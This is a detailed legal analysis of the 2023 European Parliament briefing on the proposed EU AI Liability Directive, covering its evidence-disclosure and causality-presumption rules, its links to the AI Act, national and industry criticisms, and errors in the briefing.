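# The European Parliament's 2023 briefing on the proposed AI Liability Directive

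## The briefing and the liability problem it describes

In February 2023, the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), the European Parliament's research department, published a 12-page briefing on a proposed EU law about compensation for harm from artificial intelligence (AI). The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed the law, called the AI Liability Directive, on 28 September 2022. A directive sets a result that all 27 EU member states must achieve through their own national laws. This one would have helped people harmed by an AI system obtain evidence and prove their case in national courts. It never took effect because the Commission withdrew it in October 2025.

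*Artificial intelligence liability directive* (Madiega, 2023) summarises the Commission's text, the law it would have changed and the first reactions to it. The briefing is part of "EU Legislation in Progress", a series that EPRS updates at key stages of the legislative procedure, and it gives members and staff of the Parliament background for their work. Under its disclaimer, the author alone is responsible for the content, and no opinion in it is an official position of the Parliament. This has some practical importance because the Parliament had its own position on AI liability, which differed from the Commission's.

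Madiega announced the paper on the service's blog on 14 February 2023 as a first edition, and no second edition seems to have followed. As of April 2026, the paper's official page, the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence liability directive*, was still marked "First edition", and the Parliament's history of the file, *AI liability directive*, listed no other briefing on the proposal, only a separate EPRS study from September 2024. The paper therefore covers events only up to early 2023, before negotiators had settled the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, and before Axel Voss, the German member in charge of the liability file, had published a draft report.

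### Three routes to compensation

The proposal covered non-contractual liability, meaning claims that do not depend on an agreement between the victim and the person they sue. Madiega sorts the existing law into three routes. The most general is fault-based liability, under which the victim must prove damage, another person's fault, and a causal link between the two. Fault means a negligent or deliberately harmful act or omission. A victim can bring such a claim against anyone, whatever technology was involved.

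Under strict liability, also called no-fault liability, the victim need only show that a risk for which the law holds someone responsible has materialised. National laws apply it to things like motor vehicles, aircraft and nuclear power plants, usually on the reasoning that whoever benefits from exposing the public to a risk should pay for the harm that results. The remaining route to compensation is the Product Liability Directive, a 1985 EU law that makes producers strictly liable for defective products. The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the producer was careless.

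One accident can give rise to all three types of claim. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), the study behind the proposal, gives the example of a car crash. The injured person may have a fault-based claim against the driver, a strict liability claim against the vehicle's owner and, if the car was defective, a claim against its producer.

### Why fault and causation are hard to prove

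None of these rules contains provisions specific to AI. The Commission argued for adding some because, when an AI system comes between a person's act and the damage, the victim has to prove that a particular input, for which a particular person was responsible, led the system to the particular output that did the harm. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) describes this in its recitals (the numbered reasons that precede the articles) as excessively difficult, "if not impossible", for some systems.

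Suppose that a delivery robot swerves into a pedestrian and breaks her leg. She can easily prove the collision and the injury, but proving fault is harder. One company may have built the robot, another trained its software, a third supplied the training data and a fourth sent it down that street, and she has to work out which of them did something wrong. If the software is opaque, inspecting it may not reveal why the robot swerved. If the robot also acts autonomously and keeps adapting after its sale, each company can argue that the swerve resulted from the robot's own operation and was outside the company's control. The pedestrian also has to prove that the fault caused the accident. If she showed that the training data were poor, for example, she would still have to show that the poor data made the robot swerve.

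The Parliament had described much the same problem two years earlier. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) added that AI systems often depend on external data, connect to other systems and are open to cyberattack, which increases the number of possible causes of harm. The Commission also noted that victims could face very high up-front costs and longer proceedings, and might decide not to claim at all.

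The difficulty does not arise with everything called AI. Commission staff excluded software that follows rules written by its programmers, such as much factory automation, because it leaves victims no worse off than any other software would. The proposal also left out cases in which a system only gives advice and a human then decides and acts. In those cases, the damage can be traced to a human act in the ordinary way.

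Nobody knew in 2022 how large the problem was in practice. Commission staff acknowledged that no court case had yet brought it to light, since most systems with these traits had not reached the market. Victims' difficulties were therefore a well-reasoned forecast, as was the Commission's related concern about business. The Commission expected judges to stretch existing rules case by case to reach fair results, and member states to pass diverging laws. It found plans to clarify liability in the AI strategies of Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal. Since the law of the country where damage occurs normally governs the claim, a company selling the same system across the EU could have faced 27 sets of rules.

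### Product liability and the AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive on the same day as a revision of the Product Liability Directive, which the EU replaced in 2024. Readers easily confuse the two proposals because both eased the victim's burden of proof and both covered AI. *New Product Liability Directive*, a companion EPRS briefing (De Luca, 2023), explains why the existing 1985 directive needed revising. Lawyers had long disputed whether software counted as a "product", and the directive compensated only for death, personal injury and material damage.

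| | Product Liability Directive (1985) | Revision as proposed in 2022 | AI Liability Directive as proposed in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Natural persons | Natural persons | Any natural or legal person, including an insurer that has taken over the victim's claim |
| Whom | The producer or importer, and in some cases the seller | The manufacturer, including a software maker; a firm that substantially modifies the product; in some cases importers, fulfilment services, distributors and online platforms | Anyone whose fault influenced the AI system's output, such as its developer or user |
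| For what damage | Death, personal injury, and damage above €500 to property for private use | Death; injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; property damage with no minimum; loss of data not used exclusively for professional purposes | Any damage that national law compensates |
| On what basis | A defect, regardless of fault | A defect, regardless of fault | Fault |

The practical difference is clearest when nobody is injured and no property is damaged. A job applicant wrongly rejected by biased recruitment software has no claim under either version of the product rules. Under the AI Liability Directive, the applicant could have sued the employer or the developer for fault, with help in proving the claim, if national law compensated for discrimination. A company that lost profits because of a faulty system would have been in a similar position. For physical accidents,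 both instruments would have applied, because the proposal left victims' rights under product liability law unchanged.

### The survey figures

Madiega and the Commission both cite a survey of European businesses to support the case for new rules, but they give different figures from it. Madiega writes that 33% of enterprises find liability for potential damages a major external challenge to adopting AI, while the Commission gives 43%. Both figures come from *European enterprise survey on the use of technologies based on artificial intelligence* (Kazakova, Dunne and colleagues, 2020), a telephone survey that the Commission ordered. Interviewers reached 9,640 firms with five or more employees between January and March 2020, 8,661 of them in the EU.

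The 33% refers to all EU firms, and the 43% to those that did not yet use AI but planned to within two years. The figure was 38% among firms already using AI and 27% among those with no plans to use it. All of these percentages have a narrower base than either citation suggests, because Kazakova and colleagues first asked firms whether an obstacle applied to them, then calculated the share calling it "major" only among those that said yes. For liability, 59% of all firms and 64% of those planning to adopt AI said yes. Roughly a fifth of all firms, and a little over a quarter of those planning to adopt AI, therefore regarded liability as a major obstacle.

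The Commission also wrote that liability ranked among the top three barriers to the use of AI, which is true only of external barriers. Firms cited internal barriers far more often, with 57% naming the difficulty of hiring skilled staff and 52% the cost of adoption. The questionnaire item was "liability for damage caused by AI", so firms worried about unclear law and firms worried about lawsuits of any kind would have given the same answer. Making claims easier to prove might reassure firms worried about unclear law, but it would hardly reassure those worried about being sued.

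### The Parliament's request and the Commission's choice

The Parliament had asked for stronger rules. On 20 October 2020 it adopted a resolution containing a complete draft law, by 626 votes to 25 with 40 abstentions. The draft applied to operators, meaning both those who control the risk of running an AI system and benefit from it, and those who continuously supply its data and technical support. Members compared the operator to the owner of a car. Operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable unless the harm was caused by force majeure, even if they showed that they had taken every care or argued that the system acted on its own. They would have had to carry insurance, and compensation would have been capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or significant immaterial harm.

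For all other AI systems, the Parliament kept fault-based liability but reversed the burden of proof. Courts would have presumed the operator's fault unless the operator proved that it had met its duty of care, the standard of conduct the law sets to prevent damage. The European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2022) repeated both parts of this position. Members adopted this broader resolution on 3 May 2022 by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions.

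The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2022) compares three policy options. The narrowest would only have eased the burden of proof, through court-ordered disclosure of evidence and rebuttable presumptions, which a court must accept as true unless the other side disproves them. A more ambitious option added strict liability for AI uses with a particular risk profile, possibly with compulsory insurance. The Commission chose the third option, a staged approach that would ease the burden of proof first and leave the decision on strict liability and insurance until after a review.

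The Commission gave two main reasons for postponing strict liability. Products that could endanger the public at large, and so might justify it, were not yet widely available, and businesses opposed it. In a public consultation that drew 233 responses, citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions favoured strict liability with insurance, while most business respondents considered it disproportionate. The Commission also rejected a general reversal of the burden of proof because it feared this would hamper innovation. It therefore departed from the Parliament's position on both ordinary and high-risk systems. Under its proposal, the victim would normally still have had to prove fault, and the court would have presumed only that the fault led to what the AI system did or failed to do.

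The Commission estimated that its preferred option would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025, and raise liability insurance premiums by between €5.35 million and €16.1 million a year. It conceded that it lacked the data for a robust calculation. The 2025 date was also optimistic, because Parliament and the Council still had to negotiate the law and member states would then have had two years to transpose it.

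Under the review in Article 5 of the proposal, the Commission was to report five years after the transposition deadline on how the new rules had worked, whether operators of certain AI systems should be liable without fault, and whether they needed insurance cover. It was to attach a legislative proposal "where appropriate". Because transposition would have taken two years, the Parliament would have waited about seven years from the directive's entry into force for an answer to its 2020 request, with no guarantee that the Commission would agree to it.

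### Minimum harmonisation

The Commission also limited the directive's effect on national law by choosing minimum harmonisation, in which EU rules set a floor and member states may give claimants more protection. A country could have kept or adopted rules that reversed the burden of proof, or that imposed strict liability on some activity involving AI, as long as they were compatible with EU law.

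Beyond its minimum rules, the proposal left most of the law of damages to member states. It did not define fault or causality. Member states would have kept their own rules on which kinds of damage to compensate, how to calculate compensation, how to divide liability among several wrongdoers, what to do when the victim was partly to blame, and when a claim expires. Apart from the new presumptions, they would also have kept their own rules on who bears the burden of proof and how certain a court must be. Two people injured in the same way by the same AI system could therefore have won different sums in neighbouring countries, or one could have won and the other lost.

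The Commission admitted that this approach "does not create an entirely level playing field", but defended it as the way to fit new rules into existing legal systems without friction. The Parliament had instead wanted a directly applicable regulation that would override conflicting national rules on strict liability for AI. The Commission's version was easier for governments to accept, but it left in place much of the fragmentation the Commission had cited as a reason to legislate.

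## How victims would have obtained evidence and proved causation

Under Article 3 of the proposal, courts could have ordered companies to hand over evidence about an AI system. Under Article 4, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault led to what the system did. If a defendant disobeyed an order under Article 3, the court would also have presumed fault, and the victim could then have relied on that presumed fault under Article 4. Madiega describes both articles but does not mention this connection.

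### Asking for evidence before a suit

Article 3 covered only high-risk AI systems, the category on which the draft AI Act placed its strictest duties. A court could have ordered disclosure from the system's provider, which develops the system or has it developed and markets it under its own name. It could also have ordered disclosure from a company that had taken on the provider's duties, such as an importer selling the system under its own brand, or from the user, meaning whoever runs the system under their own authority. The Commission chose these parties because the AI Act obliged them to keep records. In the Council of the European Union's *Comments from Member States* (2024), a collection of replies from 14 governments, France objected that importers and the bodies that certify AI systems might also hold useful evidence.

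Victims could have applied for a disclosure order before suing anyone, which would have helped those who did not yet know whom to sue. The victim had to suspect a specific system, ask the company for the evidence and be refused. They then had to give the court facts and evidence "sufficient to support the plausibility of a claim for damages". The Commission expected applying first to prevent hopeless lawsuits as well as help good ones. Hacker (2022) added in *The European AI Liability Directives* that court fees for a disclosure application would probably be much lower than for a full suit.

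Madiega's briefing refers only to claimants. It does not mention that people still deciding whether to sue could also have asked a court to order disclosure, or that they would first have had to be refused the evidence. For some countries, disclosure before a suit was the largest change in Article 3. Belgium told the Council of the European Union that its law has no procedure for gathering evidence before a suit, and Czechia said that it allows pre-trial disclosure only in competition cases. France and Denmark already had such procedures. Kullas and Harta (2024), in *AI Liability*, a paper for the German think tank cep, called the requirement a disproportionate intrusion into national procedure, although they noted that courts would only have needed the power to order disclosure and would not have had to use it.

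The briefing also makes the test sound stricter than it was. Madiega writes that the claimant must present "sufficient evidence to support the claim", but the proposal required only enough to make the claim plausible. It did not define plausibility, so how much evidence a claimant would have needed is uncertain. Kullas and Harta point to a similar test in EU rules on compensation for victims of cartels. In April 2023, Germany's Federal Court of Justice interpreted the German version of those rules as requiring a certain probability, though not an overwhelming one, that the claimant was owed damages, based on concrete evidence.

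Even a modest plausibility test might have stopped some victims from obtaining evidence. Hacker noted that people who suspect discrimination often cannot gather the initial facts that EU equality law requires. Hacker proposed that victims should have to prove only damage and an AI system's involvement to obtain disclosure, but would have kept the plausibility test for the company's competitors, who might use disclosure to look for trade secrets.

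### Evidence during a suit

Once a suit had begun, the claimant could have asked the court to order the defendant or another company to disclose evidence it held. Madiega correctly reports that Article 3(2) allowed an order against another company only after the claimant had made "all proportionate attempts" to get the evidence from the defendant. For instance, a pedestrian who sued the operator of a delivery robot would have had to seek the robot's records from the operator before the court could order the manufacturer to disclose them.

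The court could also have ordered a company to preserve evidence. Article 3(3) let only claimants ask for this, and the proposal defined a claimant as someone already bringing a claim. On that wording, a victim still deciding whether to sue could have asked to see a system's logs but could not have stopped the company from deleting them, unless national law offered a way. The briefing mentions the power to order preservation but not this limit.

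Courts could have ordered only disclosure that was necessary and proportionate. The European Commission's recitals give the example of disclosing only the parts of a data set that the claimant needs to prove a breach of the AI Act. Courts would have had to weigh the interests of everyone concerned, including third parties, and in particular the protection of trade secrets and confidential information, such as material on national security. A trade secret would not in itself have been a ground for refusing disclosure, but the judge could have limited the number of people with access to the documents, hearings and transcripts. The company would also have had the right to challenge the order.

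Disclosure might still have produced little that a victim could use. Article 3 covered only evidence that a company had "at its disposal". Hacker warned that a company could escape disclosure if it had never kept the records that the law required, and wanted the article to cover evidence that a company should have had. The records would mostly have been technical documents written for engineers and regulators, so claimants and judges would often have needed an expert to interpret them.

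### When a defendant disobeyed an order

If a defendant failed to disclose or preserve evidence as ordered, Article 3(5) would have required the court to presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The defendant could have submitted evidence to rebut this presumption.

Madiega misstates this rule in two ways. The briefing says that the court "would be entitled to presume", which suggests a choice, while the proposal says that it "shall presume". The briefing also says that the court would presume the claimant wanted the evidence in order to prove a breach. Under the proposal, the court presumes the breach itself, which is far more useful to the claimant.

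However, the presumption would have applied only if a defendant disobeyed an order made in a suit for damages. It would not have applied if a company refused a victim's private request, or if a company outside the suit ignored a court order. If a potential defendant disobeyed an order made before the suit, the victim would have had to sue and obtain another order before the presumption could apply.

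Varošanec and Vellinga (2023), in *Proposed AI Liability Directive*, warned that a company that valued its trade secrets more than the compensation might ignore the order, accept the presumption and pay. The victim would receive the money, but the flaw in the system would stay hidden. The appeal of this option would have depended on national law, because the proposal left courts free to enforce their orders by other means. French courts, for example, can fine a party until it produces the evidence. The confidentiality measures would also have given companies less reason to refuse.

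### The presumption of causality

In a case involving AI, causation has two links. The defendant's fault must have led to the system's output, or to its failure to produce one, and that output or failure must have caused the damage. Under Article 4, courts would have presumed only the first link.

| What the claim required | Who had to prove it under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Damage | The victim |
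| The defendant's fault | The victim, unless the court presumed fault because the defendant had disobeyed a disclosure order |
| The fault led to the AI system's output | Nobody, if the conditions of Article 4 were met; the defendant could disprove it |
| The output caused the damage | The victim |

Under Article 4(1)(a), the fault had to be a breach of a duty of care, under EU or national law, that was "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred". The European Commission gives the example of a user who ignores safety instructions and injures someone. An injured person could not have relied on a provider's failure to file required paperwork with an authority, because the filing rule does not exist to prevent injuries.

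Only some legal systems already had this requirement. Belgium told the Council of the European Union that under Belgian law any breach of a legal rule that causes damage can give rise to liability, whether or not the rule was meant to protect the victim. France feared long arguments in court about the purpose of each rule. Both governments also questioned the Commission's assurance that member states would still define fault, since Article 4 in effect described what fault had to consist of.

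Madiega's version of this condition contains the most serious error in the briefing's account of the proposal. It says that the claimant must have demonstrated that the breach "caused the damage", but a victim who could prove that would not need a presumption of causation. Under the proposal, the victim had to prove only the fault, or the court could presume it under Article 3(5), an alternative that the briefing omits. Madiega's introduction to Article 4 describes the presumed link correctly, so the briefing contradicts itself within a paragraph.

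The court also had to find it "reasonably likely" that the fault had influenced the output. It could readily have found this if a user sent a robot outside its intended operating area and the accident happened there. Failure to register the system with an authority would not have been enough. The text did not specify who had to establish the likelihood, and Hacker concluded that a country could have told its judges to investigate the question themselves, with help from a machine learning expert if necessary.

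Finally, the victim had to prove that the output, or the lack of one, gave rise to the damage. Hacker expected this to be the easiest condition to meet, since tracing an injury to an AI system's output is no harder than tracing it to the action of any other machine. The briefing describes the likelihood condition and this one accurately but cites them as "Article 1(b)" and "Article 1(c)". They are in Article 4(1)(b) and (c), while Article 1 covers the directive's subject matter and scope.

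The presumption linked the defendant's fault only to the AI system's output, so it gave victims little help when the fault came after the output. Hacker imagines a bank whose face recognition software mistakes a customer for a robber and freezes her accounts. If the bank's fault was failing to check the result, it could easily have rebutted the presumption, because a later check would not have changed the output. Belgium also raised this problem with the Council of the European Union, saying that a presumption linking the output to the damage would have been more useful in such cases.

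### Private users

Under Article 4(6), the presumption would have applied to people using an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes only if they had materially interfered with the conditions in which it operated, or if they had been required and able to set those conditions and had failed to do so. If a robot lawnmower injured a neighbour, the presumption would not have applied to an owner who had switched it on as intended, but might have applied to one who had ignored the instructions and run it on an unfenced slope beside a footpath. The neighbour could have sued either owner, but would have had to prove the whole causal chain against the first. Madiega's briefing says that private users would have had a "differentiated regime" but does not explain what it was.

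### Rebuttal and the burden of proof

Article 4(7) would have given the defendant the right to rebut the presumption, in particular by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2022), published with the proposal, gives the example of proving that something else caused it. Once the presumption applied, some of the expense of the case would have shifted to the defendant, who would have had to pay for expert evidence on how the breach had affected the system. The victim might still have needed an expert to prove the breach.

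The Commission insisted that the proposal did not reverse the burden of proof. Madiega explains that in a reversal, the victim no longer has to prove the conditions of liability, and the defendant must show that they are absent. Under the proposal, the victim kept the burden of proof but did not have to explain how the system had reached its harmful output. France nevertheless told the Council of the European Union that Article 4 would move the burden of proving causation to the defendant.

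Both descriptions are defensible. Once the conditions were met, the defendant would have lost on the link between fault and output unless it produced evidence, which has the same effect as reversing the burden of proof. But the victim would still have had to satisfy those conditions and prove, without a presumption, that the output caused the damage.

Some of the confusion about Article 4 began with the Commission's Questions & Answers, which say that once a victim has shown a relevant fault and a reasonably likely link with the AI's performance, "the court can presume that this non-compliance caused the damage". Madiega's briefing repeats this sentence almost word for word. The sentence makes a mandatory presumption optional and extends it from the AI's output to the damage. The briefing also treats the duty in Article 3(5) as optional.

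### A rejected job applicant

The same Commission document mentions recruitment software as a case in which victims would need evidence, and Madiega repeats the example. Suppose such a system rejects a woman's application without anyone at the employer reading it, and she suspects that the provider trained it on records of past hires, most of whom were men.

The claim falls under the proposal because the system rejected the applicant automatically, rather than advising a recruiter who then decided. That distinction may be hard to draw where recruiters simply follow the score. Kullas and Harta cited a December 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision because banks relied on it so heavily. The case concerned data protection law, but Kullas and Harta expected courts to look at actual practice in liability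 cases too.

The woman asks the provider what data it used, and the provider refuses to tell her. She could now ask a court to order disclosure before she sues, perhaps by showing that she met every advertised requirement and was turned down within a minute. Instead, she sues the provider at once and asks the court to make it disclose the test results and the parts of the training data that would show how the system treats women. The court grants the order, but the provider ignores it.

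The court must presume that the training data fell short of the AI Act's quality criteria, because the claimant requested the evidence to prove that breach. If she had asked only for records of the system's operation, the presumption would have covered only breaches that those records could reveal. Article 4(2), which lists the breaches that count against providers, requires the claimant to have "demonstrated" one of them. Read alone, this would exclude a presumed breach, but Article 3(5) refers to Article 4(2) by number and would make little sense if presumed breaches did not count.

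To apply the presumption of causality, the court must also accept that the data rules are directly intended to prevent discriminatory rejections, and that poor data probably influenced this one. If it accepts both, it presumes that the data led the system to reject her. The provider can still disprove the breach by producing the data after all. It can also try to show that the data made no difference, for example because the system rejected everyone without a particular licence and she did not have it.

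The applicant must still prove her loss. She can easily show that the system rejected her, but to claim the salary she would have earned, she must also show that a fair system would have given her the job. With 200 applicants for one post, it might not have. The proposal offered no help with this, and national law would have decided whether she could be compensated for a lost chance or for the discrimination itself.

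### What national law had to supply

The woman would also have needed a right to compensation under national law, because the proposal created none. In Germany, her claim against the provider would rest on the general tort rules in section 823 of the Civil Code. The law firm CMS, in its guide for employers *Regulating AI systems (Part 2)*, considers it reasonable to assume that a breach of the AI Act could also support a claim under that section. Such a claim already depends on whether the breach violated the victim's rights and whether damage followed. According to CMS, the presumption did not directly establish either point and instead added a further link, between the breach and the AI system's output.

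Her claim against the employer might have fallen outside the proposal, which covered only non-contractual claims. German labour courts treat compensation claims under the country's equal treatment act as contractual. CMS suggests that she could have brought a tort claim at the same time and used the evidence from it in both. The exclusion of contractual claims limits a promise the Commission made when it announced the proposal. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission proposes directive on civil liability rules for AI*, the Commission said the rules would make compensation easier to obtain for people "discriminated in a recruitment process involving AI technology".

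Under existing EU equality law, once such a victim presents facts suggesting discrimination, the defendant must prove that there was none. The Court of Justice also held in *Meister* that an employer's refusal to provide information can count against the employer, even though a rejected applicant has no right to that information. Under the proposal, a refusal would have counted against a defendant only after a court had ordered disclosure. Czechia asked the Council of the European Union to clarify how the two sets of rules would interact and whether liability for discrimination depends on fault. If it does not, the proposal would not have covered it.

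## How the proposal relied on the AI Act

The proposed directive covered the same systems as the AI Act but applied after they had caused harm. The Act sets duties that aim to prevent harm, and authorities enforce them through checks, monitoring and penalties. It bans only a few uses of AI, so, as Madiega explains, companies can still sell systems that pose some risk to safety or fundamental rights. The Act does not compensate people harmed by these systems. The Commission designed the proposal to help them claim compensation under national law.

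The Commission also expected liability to strengthen the Act, because the risk of being sued for breaching their duties would give companies another financial reason to comply. Cristina Frattone makes a similar case in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), noting that the Act gives individuals little they can enforce themselves beyond the rights to an explanation and to complain to the authorities.

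### Borrowed definitions

Article 2 of the proposal took its definitions of "AI system", "high-risk AI system", "provider" and "user" from the AI Act. (Madiega's briefing cites Article 1 for this.) The proposal itself defined only terms needed for a lawsuit, such as "claim for damages" and "duty of care".

The definitions borrowed from the AI Act determined which rules a victim could use. The presumption of causality could apply to any AI system, but courts could order disclosure only for high-risk ones. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a guide by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes two groups of high-risk systems: stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and systems embedded in certain regulated products. A victim of any other system could not have obtained an order under Article 3, or the presumption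 of fault that applied if a defendant disobeyed one. The European Commission justified this limit by noting that the Act's record-keeping duties applied to high-risk systems, and it did not want to make operators of less risky systems keep similar records.

The Bundesrat (2022), the chamber that represents Germany's state governments, thought the definition of "AI system" was too broad. The draft Act covered software developed with any of several listed techniques, including statistical ones, and the Bundesrat warned that any software using statistical methods would count as AI. It also wanted a narrower high-risk category that took more account of how a system was used. The European Commission replied in its *Stellungnahme der Europäischen Kommission zu dem Beschluss des Bundesrates* (2023) that these concerns were about the AI Act, and that separate definitions for liability would create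 legal uncertainty. This answer is reasonable, but it meant that the scope of the liability rules depended on negotiations over a different law.

Madiega reports the Bundesrat's criticism but not its support. The Bundesrat welcomed the disclosure rule and the presumption of causality, and thought the proposal's graduated rules on proof would fit into German liability law.

### Breaches that counted as fault

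The AI Act requires documentation and logs for high-risk systems but gives injured people no right to see them. Article 3 would have let courts order companies to hand them over. Article 4 listed the breaches of duties under the Act that could trigger the presumption of causality, five for providers in Article 4(2) and two for users in Article 4(3). The examples below illustrate each breach with a hypothetical case about recruitment software.

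| Defendant | Breach | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Developing the system with training, validation or testing data that did not meet the Act's quality criteria | Most of the training data come from men's applications |
| Provider | Failing to design the system to meet the Act's transparency requirements | Employers cannot tell what the score measures |
| Provider | Failing to design the system so that people could oversee it effectively | Recruiters cannot stop or override a rejection |
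| Provider | Failing to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The software misreads a common CV format |
| Provider | Failing to correct, withdraw or recall a non-compliant system immediately | The provider discovers a bias and keeps selling the software |
| User | Failing to follow the instructions for using or monitoring the system, or to suspend its use when appropriate | An employer screens nurses with software intended for sales jobs |
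| User | Feeding the system data, under the user's control, that were irrelevant to its intended purpose | An employer uploads applicants' holiday photographs |

The briefing mentions the first four provider duties but presents them as conditions for claims against both providers and users. It omits the duty to take corrective action and both breaches that applied to users. A reader could therefore think that an employer's fault would depend on how the provider had trained the software.

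The list was exhaustive for providers of high-risk systems. A victim could still have sued a provider for breaching some other duty, but without the presumption. The list for users was open. According to the Commission's recitals, users could also be at fault for breaching other duties under EU or national law, such as a national rule requiring them to choose a system with particular characteristics for a certain task.

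Courts deciding whether a provider had committed one of the five breaches would have had to consider its risk management. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life. Files showing that a provider had identified a bias against women and decided not to correct it would have helped the applicant prove a breach, while files showing that it had tested for bias and corrected what it found would have helped the provider. Poor risk management was not itself one of the five breaches, so the applicant would still have had to prove one of them.

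The Bundesrat noticed that these lists could sometimes leave victims of high-risk systems with less help than victims of less risky ones. For systems that were not high-risk, a breach of any relevant duty of care could trigger the presumption if causation was excessively difficult to prove and the other conditions were met. Suppose a provider sells software to a customer it knows will misuse it, and national law treats the sale as negligent. If the software is not high-risk, the presumption could apply. If it is high-risk, the victim must also find a breach on the list. The Bundesrat treated both lists as exhaustive, but the problem mainly concerned providers. The Commission's reply did not address the problem.

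Insurers objected that the lists went too far. Insurance Europe's *Updated key messages on AILD* argues that the proposal turned the Act's requirements into "a sort of obligation of result", because a breach would count as a failure even where national law found no fault. Belgium and France similarly objected that Article 4 in effect defined fault. Even so, a breach alone would not have made a company liable, because the claim still had to meet Article 4's other conditions.

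### The presumption for high-risk and other systems

Even when a claim met all these conditions, the presumption did not always apply. For high-risk systems, Article 4(4) barred the court from applying it if the defendant showed that the evidence and expertise needed to prove the causal link were "reasonably accessible" to the claimant. For other systems, Article 4(5) allowed the presumption only if the court considered the link excessively difficult for the claimant to prove.

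Madiega's briefing makes two mistakes about the exception in Article 4(4). It omits that the exception covered only high-risk systems, and it says the defendant must prove that the claimant "has" sufficient evidence and expertise. Under the proposal, the claimant could have lost the presumption without having either, as long as both were reasonably accessible. For example, a provider might have argued that a rejected applicant could get the system's logs by asking for them, but it would also have had to show that she could find someone able to interpret them. The proposal did not say how much she should have to spend on an expert.

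The Commission hoped that this exception would encourage companies to keep good records and disclose them, since better records would strengthen a company's argument that the victim could prove causation herself. That would have been fair if the records explained the output. If they only described the system in general terms, a court that accepted the argument too readily would have left the victim unable to prove causation, which was the problem the presumption was supposed to solve.

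For systems that were not high-risk, the Bundesrat objected that the requirement that causation be "excessively difficult" to prove was too vague for such an important condition. The recitals mention opacity, autonomy and the difficulty of tracing the effect of a particular input, but the Bundesrat pointed out that these problems affect a large share of AI systems and so hardly help to distinguish between cases. The proposal also gave no standard of comparison, and even without AI, the difficulty of proving causation varies too much from case to case for there to be a normal level. The Bundesrat feared years of litigation over the phrase and suggested a comparison with the difficulties that already lead national courts to ease the burden of proof.

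The European Commission replied that it had wanted to leave national courts some discretion, and that negotiators could still adjust the wording. One recital made the condition easier to meet, because claimants would not have had to explain the system's characteristics or how these made causation harder to prove. But the recital did not specify how difficult proving causation had to be.

### When a human makes the final decision

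Recital 15 of the proposed directive excluded damage caused by a human assessment that merely took an AI system's advice into account. The Commission reasoned that causation was no harder to prove in such cases than in cases without AI.

Suppose the recruitment software now only scores applicants, and a recruiter decides whom to reject. If the recruiter reads the woman's application, considers her low score and rejects her because she lacks experience, recital 15 excludes her claim. If the recruiter approves 300 rejections in an hour without opening any applications, it is hard to say that a human assessment caused the damage. Many cases would fall between these two, and the recital did not specify how much weight a person could give the score before it became more than advice.

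The Commission's reasoning also works better for claims against the employer than for claims against the provider. The applicant can trace her rejection to the recruiter's decision. But to hold the provider liable for poor training data, she must still prove that the data lowered her score, which is just as hard with a human reviewer as without one. She must also prove that the score influenced the recruiter. Adding a human reviewer therefore makes this claim harder to prove, yet it could have removed the help that the proposal offered.

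Frattone criticised the exclusion because people may follow a system's recommendation without examining it properly. Frattone argued that courts could have narrowed the exclusion by drawing on *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice's ruling on SCHUFA's credit scores. The court held that a score could itself be a decision if a bank relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, courts could have found that a human assessment did not cause the damage if an AI system's information or recommendation had substantially shaped that assessment.

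The Court's reasons partly support the analogy. In a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, it warned that treating the score as merely preparatory would risk circumvention of the law and leave a gap in protection. An employer could have created a similar gap under the proposal by having a recruiter approve every rejection. But the judgment interpreted a rule that protects people from automated decisions, whereas recital 15 was about whether AI made causation harder to prove.

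The judgment also depended on how banks used the scores. As Verfassungsblog (2023) noted soon after the ruling, the Court relied on the German court's statement that a low score led banks to refuse applicants "in almost all cases". The applicant would have needed similar evidence, such as figures on how often recruiters hired people with low scores. The employer would hold those figures, and she might have struggled to obtain them under Article 3 while it was still disputed whether the proposal covered her claim.

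### Changes to the AI Act

SMEunited, which represents small and medium-sized businesses, objected to tying liability to a law that was still under negotiation. According to Madiega, the group argued that companies could not know what they would have to disclose or which AI systems the liability rules would cover. This criticism was fair in early 2023, when the Parliament and the Council had yet to agree on the Act.

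Once the Act was final, the European Commission updated the proposal to match it and sent the new version to member states on 24 July 2024. Most changes were to terminology and article numbers. For example, "user" became "deployer", the term used in the final Act. Deployers now had to ensure that the input data they controlled were "sufficiently representative" as well as relevant. The new version also listed failure to monitor a system, or to suspend it when appropriate, as a separate third breach, although the 2022 text had already covered both. Two recitals still cited Article 29(2) of the Act for users' duties, which had moved to Article 26.

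The Commission did not address the larger problems. It kept the phrase "excessively difficult", although it had told the Bundesrat that negotiators could adjust it, and did not change the substance of recital 15 or Article 4(4). It also added nothing on general-purpose AI, which a separate EPRS study published two months later recommended the directive cover.

The Act changed again in 2026, after the Commission had withdrawn the proposal. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including recruitment software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 as the date for AI embedded in regulated products. One reason for the delay, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it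 become enforceable now* (2026), was to give the EU's standards bodies time to publish standards explaining how providers can comply.

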